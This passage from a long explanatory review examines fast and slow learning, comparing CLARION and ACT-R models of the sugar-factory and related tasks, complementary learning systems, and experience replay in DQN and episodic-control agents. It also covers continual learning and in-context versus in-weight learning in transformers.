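| Control | 1.97 | 2.28 | 2.85 | 2.61 |
| Verbalizing | 2.57 | 2.95 | 3.75 | 4.19 |
| Given 12 examples | 4.63 | 4.09 | 5.33 | 5.43 |
| Given the simple rule | 4.00 | 4.07 | 5.91 | 5.07 |

The model's scores differ from the human ones by about 0.4 on average. It reproduces the large gaps between the groups, but not all of the smaller ones. In the person task, for example, people did better with the rule than with examples, while CLARION did better with examples.

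The simple rule was to choose the level halfway between the previous output and the target, which cancels out the previous output. If output is 3 and the target is 9, the halfway level is 6, and 2 × 6 − 3 = 9. Allowing for rounding and the random changes, someone who always followed the rule would be on target in about 83 percent of trials. The group given the rule managed only 40 percent in the factory task and 59 percent in the person task. CLARION also had the rule but did not use it fully, because the upper level had a weight of only 0.2. Slusarz and Sun report using these weights throughout the Stanley simulations, so they did not need a special setting to make the model underuse the rule. People may have underused it for other reasons, such as distrusting it after a random change took them off target.

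Berry and Broadbent's 1988 experiment shows that deliberate thinking can also get in the way. Participants again tried to keep a simulated person very friendly. In the salient version, the person's response was two levels below the participant's latest input, give or take one. In the non-salient version, it was two levels below the input before that, again give or take one. After 20 trials, the experimenters told half the participants in each version to search for the underlying rule. Over the next 20 trials, they did better than the control group when the rule was salient but worse when it was not. The experimenters then told them which input mattered, and they did better than the control groups in both versions.

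CLARION reproduced the benefit of knowing which input mattered. Searching for a rule changed its scores in the right directions, but only slightly, whereas the human differences were statistically significant.

### How much the fits prove

For each condition, the researchers changed the model in a way that reflected what they believed the instructions did to people.

| What people did | Change to CLARION |
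|---|---|
| Minefield: verbalized | Lower thresholds for learning rules; replay of stored attempts |
| Minefield: verbalized heavily | Thresholds lowered further |
| Minefield: did two tasks at once | Thresholds raised substantially |
| Stanley: verbalized | Threshold for deleting rules raised from 0.15 to 0.35 |
| Stanley: saw examples or learned a rule | Examples or rule built into the upper level |
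| Berry and Broadbent: searched for a rule | Deletion threshold raised from 0.1 to 0.5; weights changed from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Berry and Broadbent: learned which input mattered | Upper level tested only rules using that input |

Raising the deletion threshold increases rule learning, as lowering the learning thresholds did in the minefield, because CLARION discards poor rules sooner and tries others. The network's learning rate also differed between experiments. It was 0.1 for Stanley's tasks and 0.04 for Berry and Broadbent's. CLARION was also given 100 practice trials before the person version of Stanley's task, to represent people's everyday social experience.

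Slusarz and Sun state that they set most parameters in advance and did not vary them to match the human data. Even so, changing a parameter to represent an instruction is a weak test of the model if the change only has to reproduce that instruction's effect. The setting for verbalizing in Stanley's experiment faced a slightly harder test, because it had to work for both tasks. It raised the model's score by 0.68 in the factory task, close to the human gain of 0.60. Both the model and people gained more in the person task, but the model's gain of 1.58 exceeded the human gain of 0.90.

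In these simulations, CLARION also had an advantage over the participants, because its upper level tested a fixed list of equations, from simple to complex, that included the correct one for every task. The salient rule belonged to the first group of equations, the non-salient rule to the second, and the factory's equation to the third. This order may have helped the model reproduce the difference between salient and non-salient rules. Because the upper level did not extract its rules from the network, the process-control results support having two levels more than they support bottom-up learning, which the minefield simulations tested more directly.

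Slusarz and Sun also report synergy, meaning that the two levels together do better than either alone. The human experiments cannot show this, because researchers cannot switch off one of a participant's levels, and any improvement after learning a rule might come from the rule alone. For the model, Slusarz and Sun cite an earlier analysis that attributed synergy partly to the different strengths of fast rule learning and gradual adjustment of Q-values. In *The Interaction of the Explicit and the Implicit in Skill Learning*, Sun, Slusarz and Terry (2005) later argued at greater length for studying the two kinds of learning together.

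### A factory model that only remembers examples

CLARION's fit would be stronger evidence for two levels if a simpler model had failed on the same data. Slusarz and Sun do not report such a comparison, and a simpler model succeeds for ordinary learning in the sugar factory. Lebiere and colleagues built that model in ACT-R, and Taatgen and Wallach later tested it on a new experiment. The model starts with a few obvious strategies, such as hiring more workers when output is too low. It stores every trial as a chunk and increasingly relies on these stored examples, without learning the equation.

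Suppose output is 2,000 tons and the target is 9,000. If the model has no exact match in memory, it can use a similar example, such as one in which 500 workers raised output from 1,000 to 8,000 tons. ACT-R lowers the activation of an inexact match by

penalty = MP × Σ(1 − similarity),

where MP is a fixed number and the similarity of two quantities is the smaller divided by the larger. Here the similarities are 0.5 for the starting outputs and 0.89 for the results, so the penalty is 0.61 × MP. If the example is still active enough, the model hires 500 workers. The equation then gives an output of 8,000 tons, which counts as on target.

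Taatgen and Wallach asked 20 students to run the factory for 40 trials and 20 others to watch recordings of those trials. Both groups then ran it for another 40 trials. The first group was on target an average of 10.2 times and the second 9.5 times, compared with about 5 for random choices. The model, which began with the same examples each student had seen, performed within the human range. Its one adjustable parameter was the amount of noise in memory.

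The model could also explain why some people control the factory well but answer questions about it poorly. They spend most of their time near the target, so they see few other situations and have few examples to draw on when an experimenter asks about those situations. Poor controllers see more of what the factory can do. A single store of examples could therefore produce the gap between performance and knowledge that Berry and Broadbent had taken as a sign of implicit learning.

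The example-based model has not ruled out CLARION either. Taatgen and Wallach did not apply it to Stanley's verbalizing group or to the people in Berry and Broadbent's study who searched for rules. A rival model by Zoltan Dienes and Richard Fahey also used stored examples but remembered only successful trials, and it fitted some of the same factory data equally well. Since those data cannot distinguish between the two models, they are unlikely to reveal much about how the mind represents a skill. Searching for a non-salient rule can harm performance, which suggests that people have at least two ways to do the task and that a bad hypothesis can displace the better one. But the better way could be recalling examples, which would not require a separate network.

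*Dual Learning Processes in Interactive Skill Acquisition* (2008), in which some participants had a distracting second task, provides stronger evidence for two processes. The results suggested a declarative process that gave credit to several actions at once and a slower process that passed credit backward from the feedback, as Q-learning does. Both operated during training, and which one dominated people's choices could depend on how much attention was available.

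ACT-R researchers still describe learning from stored examples as implicit, but they define the word differently. Lebiere and colleagues count learning as implicit if it happens automatically as a by-product of doing a task, and as explicit if it results from a goal to learn. Storing a factory trial is implicit in this sense, but the stored trial is a declarative chunk, a kind of knowledge that, in ACT-R, is available to consciousness. People can learn something unintentionally and still report it, as when they remember what a colleague wore yesterday.

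### Separating "implicit" from "procedural"

In the 1998 version of CLARION, the lower level held implicit, procedural knowledge and the upper level held explicit, declarative knowledge. Later versions treat implicit versus explicit and procedural versus declarative as independent distinctions. *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* (Sun, 2024) describes one subsystem for actions and another for facts and reasoning, each with an explicit and an implicit level. A third subsystem handles motivation, and a fourth regulates the others. The examples below illustrate the four combinations.

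| | Explicit level: symbols and rules | Implicit level: neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural: how to act | "If a mine is straight ahead, turn left" | A trained tendency to turn left |
| Declarative: what is the case | "Paris is the capital of France" | An association that brings Paris to mind at the mention of the Eiffel Tower |

This arrangement can classify cases that a two-part scheme handles badly, such as a learner driver's spoken instructions, which are explicit but concern action. Its apparent conflict with Squire is partly a matter of terminology, because Sun calls any knowledge about facts declarative. CLARION's implicit declarative level is therefore not evidence that people have unconscious memories of the kind Squire denies.

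CLARION's treatment of "implicit" raises a different problem, because Sun's group assumes that people cannot report knowledge of the kind held in a network. The group represents implicit knowledge with networks because their individual units usually have no meaning that anyone can name, whereas each rule is easy to interpret. That makes the network hard for a researcher to read, but it does not show that a person could not report the knowledge. The two levels clearly differ in format and speed, since CLARION adds a rule in one step and adjusts its network gradually.

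### A language model as the implicit level

Sun proposes replacing CLARION's small networks with large language models. Sun compares what these models learn from vast amounts of text to human intuition, which people also gain from repeated experience and often cannot fully explain. In the most ambitious version, language models would handle all of CLARION's implicit processes, with separate models for reasoning and for action. The explicit level would prompt them and use symbolic rules to check, correct or replace their answers. It could also learn new rules from their outputs, which would extend bottom-up learning to far more complex tasks than steering a simulated submarine.

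Sun illustrates the value of explicit guidance with a puzzle about planting four trees at equal distances from one another. The solution is to plant them at the corners of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. A language model failed when Sun asked it directly, even with the hint that space has three dimensions. It succeeded after Sun added that the solution was simple and asked for fewer than 30 words. This is weak evidence for the design because a person wrote the hint, no symbolic program was involved, and a single success might have been luck.

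The article presents a design but does not test a working version. Others had begun to explore similar combinations in 2023, and designers of language agents have borrowed several memory types from cognitive architectures. The argument relies on 2023 assessments that found language models weak at planning and at going back to correct mistakes. Later models often do both in long passages of written reasoning, so a language model no longer fits neatly into the implicit half of CLARION. A separate symbolic level could still help enforce exact rules or keep a record that a person can check.

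### Squire's taxonomy as a way to classify programs

Kotseruba and Tsotsos used Squire's taxonomy to classify learning in 84 cognitive architectures. Their categories were declarative, perceptual, procedural, associative and non-associative learning, and priming. Nearly half the architectures used reinforcement learning, which the survey counts as associative. Nineteen did not learn, often because their builders only wanted to reproduce skilled human performance.

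An architecture can fall into several categories. ACT-R learns declaratively by adding chunks, and it models priming by spreading activation from one concept to related ones. CLARION also adds chunks. The survey lists CLARION's extraction of explicit rules under procedural learning, although Sun and colleagues had described those rules as declarative. Both labels are reasonable because the rules are statements about how to act.

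Squire could check such a classification against the effects of brain damage, but the survey's classification is based on what each program learns and how its designers describe it. The survey's categories are convenient for comparing architectures, but they are not evidence that an artificial agent needs a separate mechanism for each. NARS, one of the architectures in the survey, stores facts, events and procedures as sentences in a single formal language.

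## Fast and slow learning systems, and replay in reinforcement learning

Like CLARION, the theory of complementary learning systems pairs fast learning with gradual learning, but it assigns them to different parts of the brain. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) argued that the hippocampus learns quickly, the neocortex learns slowly, and neither could replace the other. AI researchers have since cited the theory as a reason to give agents a store of past experiences.

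### Why a network needs slow, mixed practice

McClelland and colleagues started from a network that David Rumelhart had trained on facts about living things. Given "robin" and "can", for example, it had to switch on "grow", "move" and "fly". When they repeated the training, the network's internal patterns were still haphazard after 25 passes through the facts, and the pattern for oak resembled the one for canary. By 200 passes it separated plants from animals, and by 500 it separated trees from flowers and birds from fish. The network learned these groups because similar things require similar answers. After further training that added only the fact that a sparrow is a bird, it also gave sparrows the properties that robins and canaries share.

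Learning of this kind needs small steps, partly because single experiences can mislead. Suppose a network estimates a 0.95 probability that a bird can fly, and is then trained on a penguin. If each new case moves the estimate 1 percent of the way towards the observed outcome, the estimate falls to about 0.94. If each case moves it all the way, it falls to 0, and the network loses what it learned from every earlier bird. Small steps also help because the best change to one weight depends on all the others, so large simultaneous changes can undo one another.

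The order of training matters too, as a network with only two weights can show. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results:

output = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂.

Both weights start at 0. The network should output 1 for the first item, (1, 1), and 0 for the second, (1, 0). The table shows the result of training on one item at a time until the network gets it right.

| Latest training | w₁ | w₂ | Output for (1, 1), target 1 | Output for (1, 0), target 0 |
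|---|---|---|---|---|
| First item | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second item | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| First item again | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Second item again | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Many more rounds | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Training on the second item alone halves the network's output for the first, because both outputs depend on w₁. The weights (0, 1) would give the correct output for both items, but the network approaches them only if training keeps including the first item. Each round of training on both items halves the remaining error.

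In larger networks the loss can be almost total. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen named this catastrophic interference in 1989, after training a network on a standard memory experiment. In the experiment, people learn a list of word pairs such as "locomotive–dishtowel", then a second list that pairs the same first words with new ones, such as "locomotive–banana". After learning the second list well, they can still recall more than half of the first. The network had forgotten nearly all of the first list before it got any answers right on the second.

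McClelland and colleagues found a milder version when they taught Rumelhart's network that penguins can swim but not fly. When they trained it on the penguin facts alone, it learned them quickly but began to treat other animals, and to some extent plants, as swimmers that could not fly. When they mixed the penguin facts with the old ones, it learned more slowly and forgot very little. The learning rate was the same both times, so the mixing caused the difference.

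### A fast store that teaches the slow one

Experiences are often spread unevenly over time. A person may see a penguin once, remember it the next day, and not see another for years. McClelland and colleagues proposed that the hippocampus stores the event at once and later reactivates it many times, among other experiences. Each reactivation, or replay, changes the neocortex slightly. This consolidation is slow because faster changes would damage existing knowledge.

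The hippocampus avoids this damage through pattern separation, which gives even similar events distinct patterns of activity. In the two-weight example, each item would get its own unit and weight, so the network could store each answer in one exposure without interference. But because separate records don't capture what the items have in common, the network would have no answer for a new input, (0, 1), while the network trained on the mixture would answer 1.

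The reverse process, pattern completion, retrieves a whole event from part of it. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) gives the example of an animal that meets a lion at a watering hole. Seeing the watering hole again reactivates the rest of the memory, including the lion, so the animal can stay away without a second encounter.

Evidence for consolidation comes from the timing of brain damage. In two experiments on rats, damage to the hippocampal system within a day of learning reduced performance to chance, but later damage did much less harm. If the brain had simply made a short-lived copy and a long-lasting copy at the start, rats should not have done better when the damage came later, so something must have changed between the learning and the damage. Recordings also showed that cells in the rat hippocampus that fired together while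 a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. By 2016, other experimenters had found that disrupting the bursts of activity that carry this replay impaired consolidation, which is stronger evidence that replay contributes to it.

### How the theory changed in 2016

Kumaran and colleagues revised the theory to make both systems less specialised. The original version attributed generalisation mainly to the neocortex. But people who learn that A goes with B and B with C can often link A to C within a single session, and the hippocampus takes part. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus can do this while storing the two pairs separately, because recalling the first pair brings B to mind, and B then cues the second pair.

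The neocortex can also learn quickly in some circumstances. Rats spent several weeks learning to match six flavours to food locations in an arena. They then learned the locations for two new flavours from one exposure each, and still remembered them after surgeons removed the hippocampus two days later. Rats in an unfamiliar arena did not learn this quickly. Similarly, in a simulation using Rumelhart's facts, a network quickly learned about a new bird that could fly, but needed slow, mixed practice to learn about a bird that could swim and not fly. The learning rate was the same in both cases, so the speed depended on how well the new fact fitted what the network had already learned.

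The third change concerned which memories the brain replays. A child who has met many friendly dogs and one aggressive dog needs to remember the aggressive one. Kumaran and colleagues propose that the hippocampus replays such events more often than their frequency would justify, so that ordinary experiences do not outweigh them. They add that this could sometimes do harm, as when a traumatic memory keeps returning.

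### A division by speed, not awareness

The hippocampus and neocortex do not correspond to Squire's declarative and nondeclarative branches. Zhang notes that researchers associate episodic memory mainly with the hippocampus and semantic memory with the neocortex, but both kinds of memory are declarative. When a memory of last week's lesson gradually becomes general knowledge, it moves from one system to the other but remains declarative.

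| | Hippocampus | Neocortex |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Fast | Usually slow |
| Declarative memory | New facts and events | Established facts and events |
| Nondeclarative memory | None, according to Squire | Priming and some skills |

On this theory, amnesic patients can still learn mirror drawing because small changes accumulate in the neocortex and other regions that the operation spared. The slow system therefore supports both declarative and nondeclarative memory. The fast system is not defined by awareness. McClelland and colleagues note that after seeing an unrelated pair of words once, healthy people complete one of the words more readily when the other is present, but profoundly amnesic patients do not. They concluded that forming such an association in one exposure requires the hippocampal system, whether or not the person consciously remembers it. Kumaran and colleagues place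 episodic, semantic and implicit memory on a continuum, with tasks drawing on the two systems in different proportions.

An engineer can therefore cite this theory as a reason to add a fast-learning store to a slow-learning network, but not as evidence that the agent needs separate conscious and unconscious systems.

### The replay buffer of the Atari agent

The best-known agent with such a store is the deep Q-network, or DQN, which the company DeepMind built to play Atari video games. It learned from the screen image and the score, using the Q-learning method described earlier. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), describe a training loop that runs as follows:

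1. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but sometimes takes a random one so that it keeps exploring.
2. It stores the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation in a replay buffer, which holds the million most recent frames.
3. It draws 32 stored experiences at random.
4. It adjusts its weights by a Q-learning update on those 32 experiences.

A second copy of the network, refreshed only occasionally, estimates the future rewards used in each update. Without this copy, raising the value of one action could also raise the target that the network is being trained toward.

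Random draws let the agent learn from each experience many times. They also break up runs of successive frames, which are nearly identical and teach the network little that is new when it trains on them in order. The agent's current habits also determine what it sees next. If it comes to favour moving left, most new experiences come from the left of the screen, and training on those alone can strengthen the bias or make learning unstable. The buffer mixes in experiences from before the habit formed. Q-learning can use these old experiences because its update is based on the best next action, not on what the current network would have done.

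DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of 49 games. On 29 of the 49, its improvement over random play was at least 75 percent of a professional games tester's. The Google Research blog post *From Pixels to Actions* reports that the agent's performance deteriorated severely when replay was switched off.

The agent still learned slowly, training on about 38 days' worth of play per game, while the tester had practised each for about two hours. The agent also failed at games that required long plans, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. Replay prevented it from forgetting earlier situations within a game, but Mnih and colleagues trained a new network for each game, so the experiment did not test whether one network could learn all 49 in turn. If one network had been trained that way, a buffer that kept only recent frames would eventually have discarded those from the first game.

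Uniform sampling was another weakness, since it replayed a rare success no more often than an uneventful moment. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) used the size of the network's error to estimate how important each experience was, and replayed important experiences more often. This version beat ordinary DQN on 41 of 49 games. It resembles the preferential replay that Kumaran and colleagues later proposed for the hippocampus, although surprise is only one of several things that might make an event important to an animal.

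### Where replay came from

Replay was used in reinforcement learning before McClelland and colleagues published their theory. *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992) introduced it as one of three ways to speed up learning, along with planning with a learned model of the world and lessons from a teacher.

DeepMind's first paper on the Atari agent, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), used the same basic method on seven games. It credited only Lin's work for replay and justified replay by its effect on training, without citing any neuroscience. The 2015 paper, which added Kumaran and Hassabis as authors, called replay "biologically inspired" and cited McClelland and colleagues alongside Lin. Kumaran and Hassabis's 2016 review went further, describing this line of research as inspired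 by McClelland and colleagues' theory. Kumaran told Research & Development World the same about parts of the Atari network.

In the published record, experience replay came from engineering, and the biological explanation appeared later. Neuroscience may still have influenced DeepMind's decision to use it. *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, 2017) notes that AI researchers have sometimes drawn on neuroscience without acknowledging it, and two of the people who describe the influence worked on the agent. But Lin's method already existed and its benefits can be explained without reference to the brain, so DQN's success is weak evidence for designing agents by copying the brain.

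DQN also implements only part of the theory. Its replay buffer helps to train the network, but the agent never consults the buffer when choosing an action. By contrast, an animal that avoids a watering hole where it met a lion uses its memory of that encounter directly.

### Acting directly from past episodes

In episodic control, an agent recalls actions that have worked and repeats them. The idea clearly came to engineering from neuroscience. In *Hippocampal Contributions to Control* (2007), Máté Lengyel and Peter Dayan argued that the hippocampus could guide behaviour in this way. Their simulations suggested that it works best when an animal has little experience, because the animal can't yet plan reliably and hasn't had time to learn action values gradually.

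Charles Blundell and colleagues turned the idea into an Atari agent in *Model-Free Episodic Control* (2016). For each situation and action, the agent keeps the highest total reward that has ever followed:

new value = max(old value, reward collected from here to the end).

For each action in a given situation, the agent stores the highest total reward that has followed, so if moving left has led to totals of 5, 8 and 2, it stores 8. In a familiar situation, it picks the action with the highest stored value. In a new situation, it averages the values from the most similar situations in memory. A single success can therefore change its behaviour at once, whereas DQN would need many small updates. The agent learned faster than DQN early in training, but on some games slower learners later overtook it.

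Keeping the maximum works well when an action reliably has the same result, but when results vary, it makes the agent overvalue actions that once got lucky. Suppose one action always earns 3 points, and another earns 10 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The second is worth only 1 point on average, but after one lucky attempt the agent values it at 10 and prefers it from then on.

*Neural Episodic Control* (2017), by Alexander Pritzel and colleagues, addressed this by moving each stored value towards new results instead of keeping the maximum. It also trained a network to judge which situations were similar. The value of an action is a weighted average of stored values,

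value = Σ wᵢ × vᵢ,

where each weight wᵢ is larger the closer the stored situation is to the present one, and the weights add up to 1. If two remembered situations have weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and values of 8 and 4, the estimate is 7. The network learns slowly while the stored values change quickly, so this design comes closer to complementary learning systems than DQN does. It learned much faster than DQN across a large set of Atari games, though its lead over the best replay-based agents disappeared with longer training. Its memory also had to keep a large number of records for every possible action.

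Later agents overcame many of these limits by other means. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set, including *Montezuma's Revenge*. It used replay, as well as an episodic memory that served mainly to reward it for reaching unfamiliar situations. In 2021, EfficientZero exceeded average human scores on a 26-game benchmark after two hours of play per game, by learning a model of each game and planning with it. Fast learning therefore doesn't require acting directly from stored episodes, although episodic control was an early way to achieve it.

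### When "explicit" means a photograph

As researchers combined ideas about memory, the psychological terms lost their original meanings. Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2023), in *Dual Cognitive Architecture*, describe an image classifier, DUCA, that learns a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. They cite both CLARION and the 2016 revision of complementary learning systems. DUCA has three networks and a small buffer:

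| Name in DUCA | What it does | Module in DUCA |
|---|---|---|
| Working model | Learns from ordinary photographs | Explicit |
| Inductive bias learner | Learns from versions of the images that emphasise shape | Implicit |
| Semantic memory | Keeps a slowly changing average of the working model's weights | Implicit |
| Episodic memory | Stores a few hundred old images for replay | No module |

From time to time, the program updates the semantic memory by

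new weight = d × old weight + (1 − d) × working model's weight,

where d is a number close to 1. If d is 0.99, the old weight 0.5 and the working model's weight 0.9, the new weight is 0.504. The program also trains the networks to give similar outputs to one another. For the final classification it uses only the semantic memory.

DUCA's division between implicit and explicit does not match the psychological one. Semantic memory is declarative in Squire's taxonomy, but DUCA puts it in the implicit module. In CLARION, the explicit level holds rules that a person can read, while DUCA's explicit module is a neural network much like the other two in the system. Psychologists call knowledge implicit when the learner cannot report it, but Gowda and colleagues describe implicit knowledge as indirect, meaning that it takes further processing to obtain. An outline extracted from a photograph is indirect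 in this sense, though a person could easily describe it.

The design can still work. One test divides ten kinds of object, such as cats and lorries, into five tasks of two kinds each. After learning all five tasks, the classifier must choose among all ten kinds. For methods that use a buffer, the figures below are for one that holds 200 images.

| Training method | Correct after all five tasks |
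|---|---|
| One task after another, no replay | 19.6% |
| Simple replay | 44.8% |
| CLS-ER, replay with two averaged networks | 66.2% |
| DUCA | 70.0% |
| All tasks mixed from the start | 92.2% |

Without replay, the network could recognise little more than the last two kinds of object it had learned, which make up 20 percent of the test. Storing 200 images more than doubled its score. DUCA's lead over CLS-ER, an earlier method named after complementary learning systems, was 3.9 percentage points and shrank to 1.0 when the buffer held 500 images. Gowda and colleagues attribute the lead to the shape information. Shape information has no special connection with implicit memory, and the result would be the same if the module were called a "shape network". DUCA still scored far below a network trained on all the kinds of object together.

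### Replay in continual learning since 2025

In AI, continual learning means learning a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones. Replay was still a standard method for it in 2025, including for language models. Developers who train an existing model on new text often mix in some of the old text, as McClelland and colleagues mixed penguins with robins. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), Istabrak Abbes and colleagues trained existing models on new languages and found that replay reduced forgetting. Replaying a small share of old text was a better use of computing power than making the model larger, but replaying a large share was not.

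Replay is less central to the reinforcement learning that trains language models to reason. Common methods generate new attempts, learn from them once or a few times, and discard them, because their updates are designed for attempts produced by a model close to the current one. Q-learning is better suited to reusing old attempts.

Replay also has a limitation that better sampling may not remove. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke, McClelland and colleagues (2025) argue that training a network's weights on an experience mostly teaches what the current task requires. The same experience may hold information that matters only for a later, quite different task. For example, a rat that is neither hungry nor thirsty can walk past food in a maze and still find it quickly when it is hungry. An agent that keeps the original record can consult it once the new task is known. This helped in their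 tests, but they used an ideal retrieval system that supplied relevant records. An agent would still have to learn which memories to look up.

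## Learning in context and learning in weights within one network

CLARION and the theory of complementary learning systems both assign fast and gradual learning to separate parts of a mind or brain. A large language model is a single network, yet it learns gradually in its weights and immediately from examples in its context window. Two projects from 2025 used this to revisit questions from psychology. One tested whether a single network could reproduce behaviour that psychologists had taken as evidence for two learning systems. The other examined why a model can use a fact flexibly when it is in the context window, but often can't after learning it in its weights.

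### Blocked and mixed practice in people

A teacher helping someone learn to sort lines of different lengths and angles into two categories could show all the examples of category A before any of category B, or shuffle them. Psychologists call the first order blocked and the second interleaved. In 2016 Sharon Noh and colleagues reported that people learned better from blocked examples when a single feature decided the category, so that short lines went in A and long ones in B. When the category depended on length and angle together, in a way that is hard to put into words, people learned better from interleaved examples.

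Neither effect was large. *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) reports an advantage of 0.47 standard deviations for blocking when there is a simple rule, and 0.33 for interleaving when there is not. At those sizes, the average learner with the better order does better than about 68 percent of those with the worse order in the first case, and about 63 percent in the second.

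Psychologists explained the reversal by proposing two systems. An explicit system tests hypotheses, and seeing related examples together makes a simple rule easier to spot. A procedural system combines information gradually and takes over when no simple rule works. Ordinary neural networks could account for only half of the reversal, because catastrophic interference makes them do better with mixed examples whatever the categories are.

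### Sorting lines with and without learning in context

Russin and colleagues converted the line task into text for a transformer, the type of network behind most large language models. Eight lengths and eight angles gave 64 possible lines. In the rule-like task, one feature determined a line's category. In the rotated task, they rotated the boundary between the categories by 45 degrees, so the category depended on both features, for example on whether a line's length ranked higher than its angle. The network learned from 32 lines, 16 in each category, in blocked or mixed order. The researchers then tested it on the 32 lines it had not seen.

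One network started with random weights and could learn only by changing them. A second could also learn in context, because the experimenters had first trained it on 12,000 other sorting tasks. Each training input listed 32 labelled items and then one unlabelled item, whose label the network had to supply. Memorising answers did not help because the features and labels varied from task to task. The network could reduce its error only by getting better at working out each new task from the examples in the input. Researchers call this metalearning, or learning how to learn. It changes the weights so that the network can use whatever examples the input contains. Transformers do this through attention, a mechanism that determines how much each item in the input affects the processing of the others.

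The experimenters then froze the second network's weights and gave it new tasks. The study's preprint, *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (2024), gives these accuracies. The weights-only column covers the 32 trained lines, and the context-only column covers new lines.

| Task | Order | Weights only | Context only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-like | Blocked | 50.0% | 99.1% |
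| Rule-like | Mixed | 100.0% | 88.9% |
| Rotated | Blocked | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Rotated | Mixed | 97.9% | 62.8% |

The weights-only network forgot category A while it trained on B. It scored 50 percent, the same as a network that answers "B" to everything. That answer is always right during the second block, so training on that block never penalizes it. The context-only network did better with blocks, and much better when there was a simple rule.

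Finally, the experimenters let the second network change its weights as it learned the new tasks. In the rotated task it reached 100 percent with interleaved examples but only 61.8 percent with blocked ones. The same network had therefore learned better from blocked examples when the task had a simple rule and from interleaved examples when it did not, as people do.

The network matches people less closely than this suggests. The blocking advantage was measured on new lines, before any weights had changed, while the interleaving advantage was measured on trained lines, after they had changed. In the rule-like task, the network did worse at first with mixed examples but soon caught up once its weights could change. If the experimenters had measured everything at the end of training, they might have found little blocking advantage.

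### Why success in context leaves the weights alone

The two kinds of learning interact because errors drive weight changes. In a network that gives a probability to each possible answer, the training signal for the correct answer is

signal = 1 − p,

where p is the probability that the network gave to that answer. Suppose the examples in context make the rule obvious and the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99. The signal is then 0.01. If the examples leave it unsure and p is 0.6, the signal is 0.4, which is 40 times as strong.

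When a rule is easy to pick up in context, the network makes few errors, so its weights barely change. Blocked examples then do no harm, because training on B overwrites very little. When the network can't find the rule in context, it makes many errors and its weights change a lot. Training on B then erases what the weights had learned about A, unless the examples are mixed.

What a network learns in context is lost when the examples leave the context window, unless it also changes the weights. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2025), a later preprint of the same study, describes an experiment that tested this by randomly blocking the network's attention to some of the examples in its context. With more blocking, the network generalised worse from the examples and took longer to learn. But it also made more errors while learning, so its weights changed more,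 and it later remembered the answers better when there were no examples in its context.

Earlier experiments similarly found that when people have to keep track of more items at once, they learn more slowly and their brains show stronger signals of unexpected outcomes, but they remember more afterwards. Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025) reports Frank's explanation that errors prompt the brain to update long-term memory, while actions learned in context without error prompt less updating. This follows directly from how training works in the network, but in people it is a plausible account of a correlation, and harder practice could also help memory in other ways.

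### Coloured animals on a grid

Russin and colleagues also tested whether the network could combine what it had learned, using a task that Ronald Dekker and colleagues had given to people in 2022. Each of 25 coloured animals had a place on a five-by-five grid. The colour determined the column and the animal the row, or the other way round. Participants learned the places of only nine animals, which filled one complete row and one complete column. When colour determines the column, if a blue elephant belongs in column 3 and a red alligator in row 2, then a blue alligator must belong in column 3, row 2, even if its place was never shown.

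The order of the examples mattered here too. Of the 58 people who saw the whole row before the whole column, or the reverse, 47 could place the other 16 animals, compared with 36 of the 60 who saw the same kind of examples shuffled.

A network that learned only in its weights mastered all nine examples when they were shuffled, but did badly on the other 16 animals. The metalearning network, with its weights frozen, placed every new animal correctly after blocked examples, but was right only 23.3 percent of the time after shuffled ones. In a rotated version of the grid, where changing either the colour or the animal altered both coordinates, it was right less than 1 percent of the time.

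The fall from 100 to 23.3 percent is much larger than the difference between the two groups of people, even though the shuffled input still contains all nine examples. Metalearning was also unreliable on this task. Russin and colleagues excluded networks that scored below 90 percent when learning in context, and the trial counts in the preprint suggest that only three of the ten they trained passed.

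### Where the blocking advantage came from

All 12,000 metalearning tasks had a simple rule and blocked examples. Russin and colleagues chose them to produce a network that learns better under these conditions. To test how much this choice mattered, they trained another network on rotated grids. This second network showed the opposite pattern. It learned new rotated grids in context, and did so better when examples were blocked, but it did poorly on ordinary grids and showed forgetting when it had to learn them in its weights.

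Learning in context does not by itself favour the rules that people find simple. A rotated rule can be just as short once someone knows which combination of features to look at. The experiments show that one network can have both learning profiles, but not why people have them. Russin and colleagues suspect that the human blocking advantage also depends on how the brain works, including its limited working memory, which their transformers lacked.

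Pretrained language models are a fairer test because nobody chose their training text to produce a blocking advantage. Russin and colleagues gave two models from 2023 the grid task entirely in context.

| Model | Ordinary grid, blocked | Ordinary grid, mixed | Rotated grid, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 93.9% | 83.0% | About 24% |
| GPT-3.5 | 96.3% | 78.8% | Below 2% |

The blocking advantage was statistically significant for Llama 2 but not for GPT-3.5, which was tested on only 80 trials per condition. Russin and colleagues speculate that the advantage arises because human writing tends to keep related points together. We can infer little about current models from the failures on the rotated grid, because GPT-3.5 had to answer in at most seven tokens (words or pieces of words) and could not work out the answer in writing first, as later models do.

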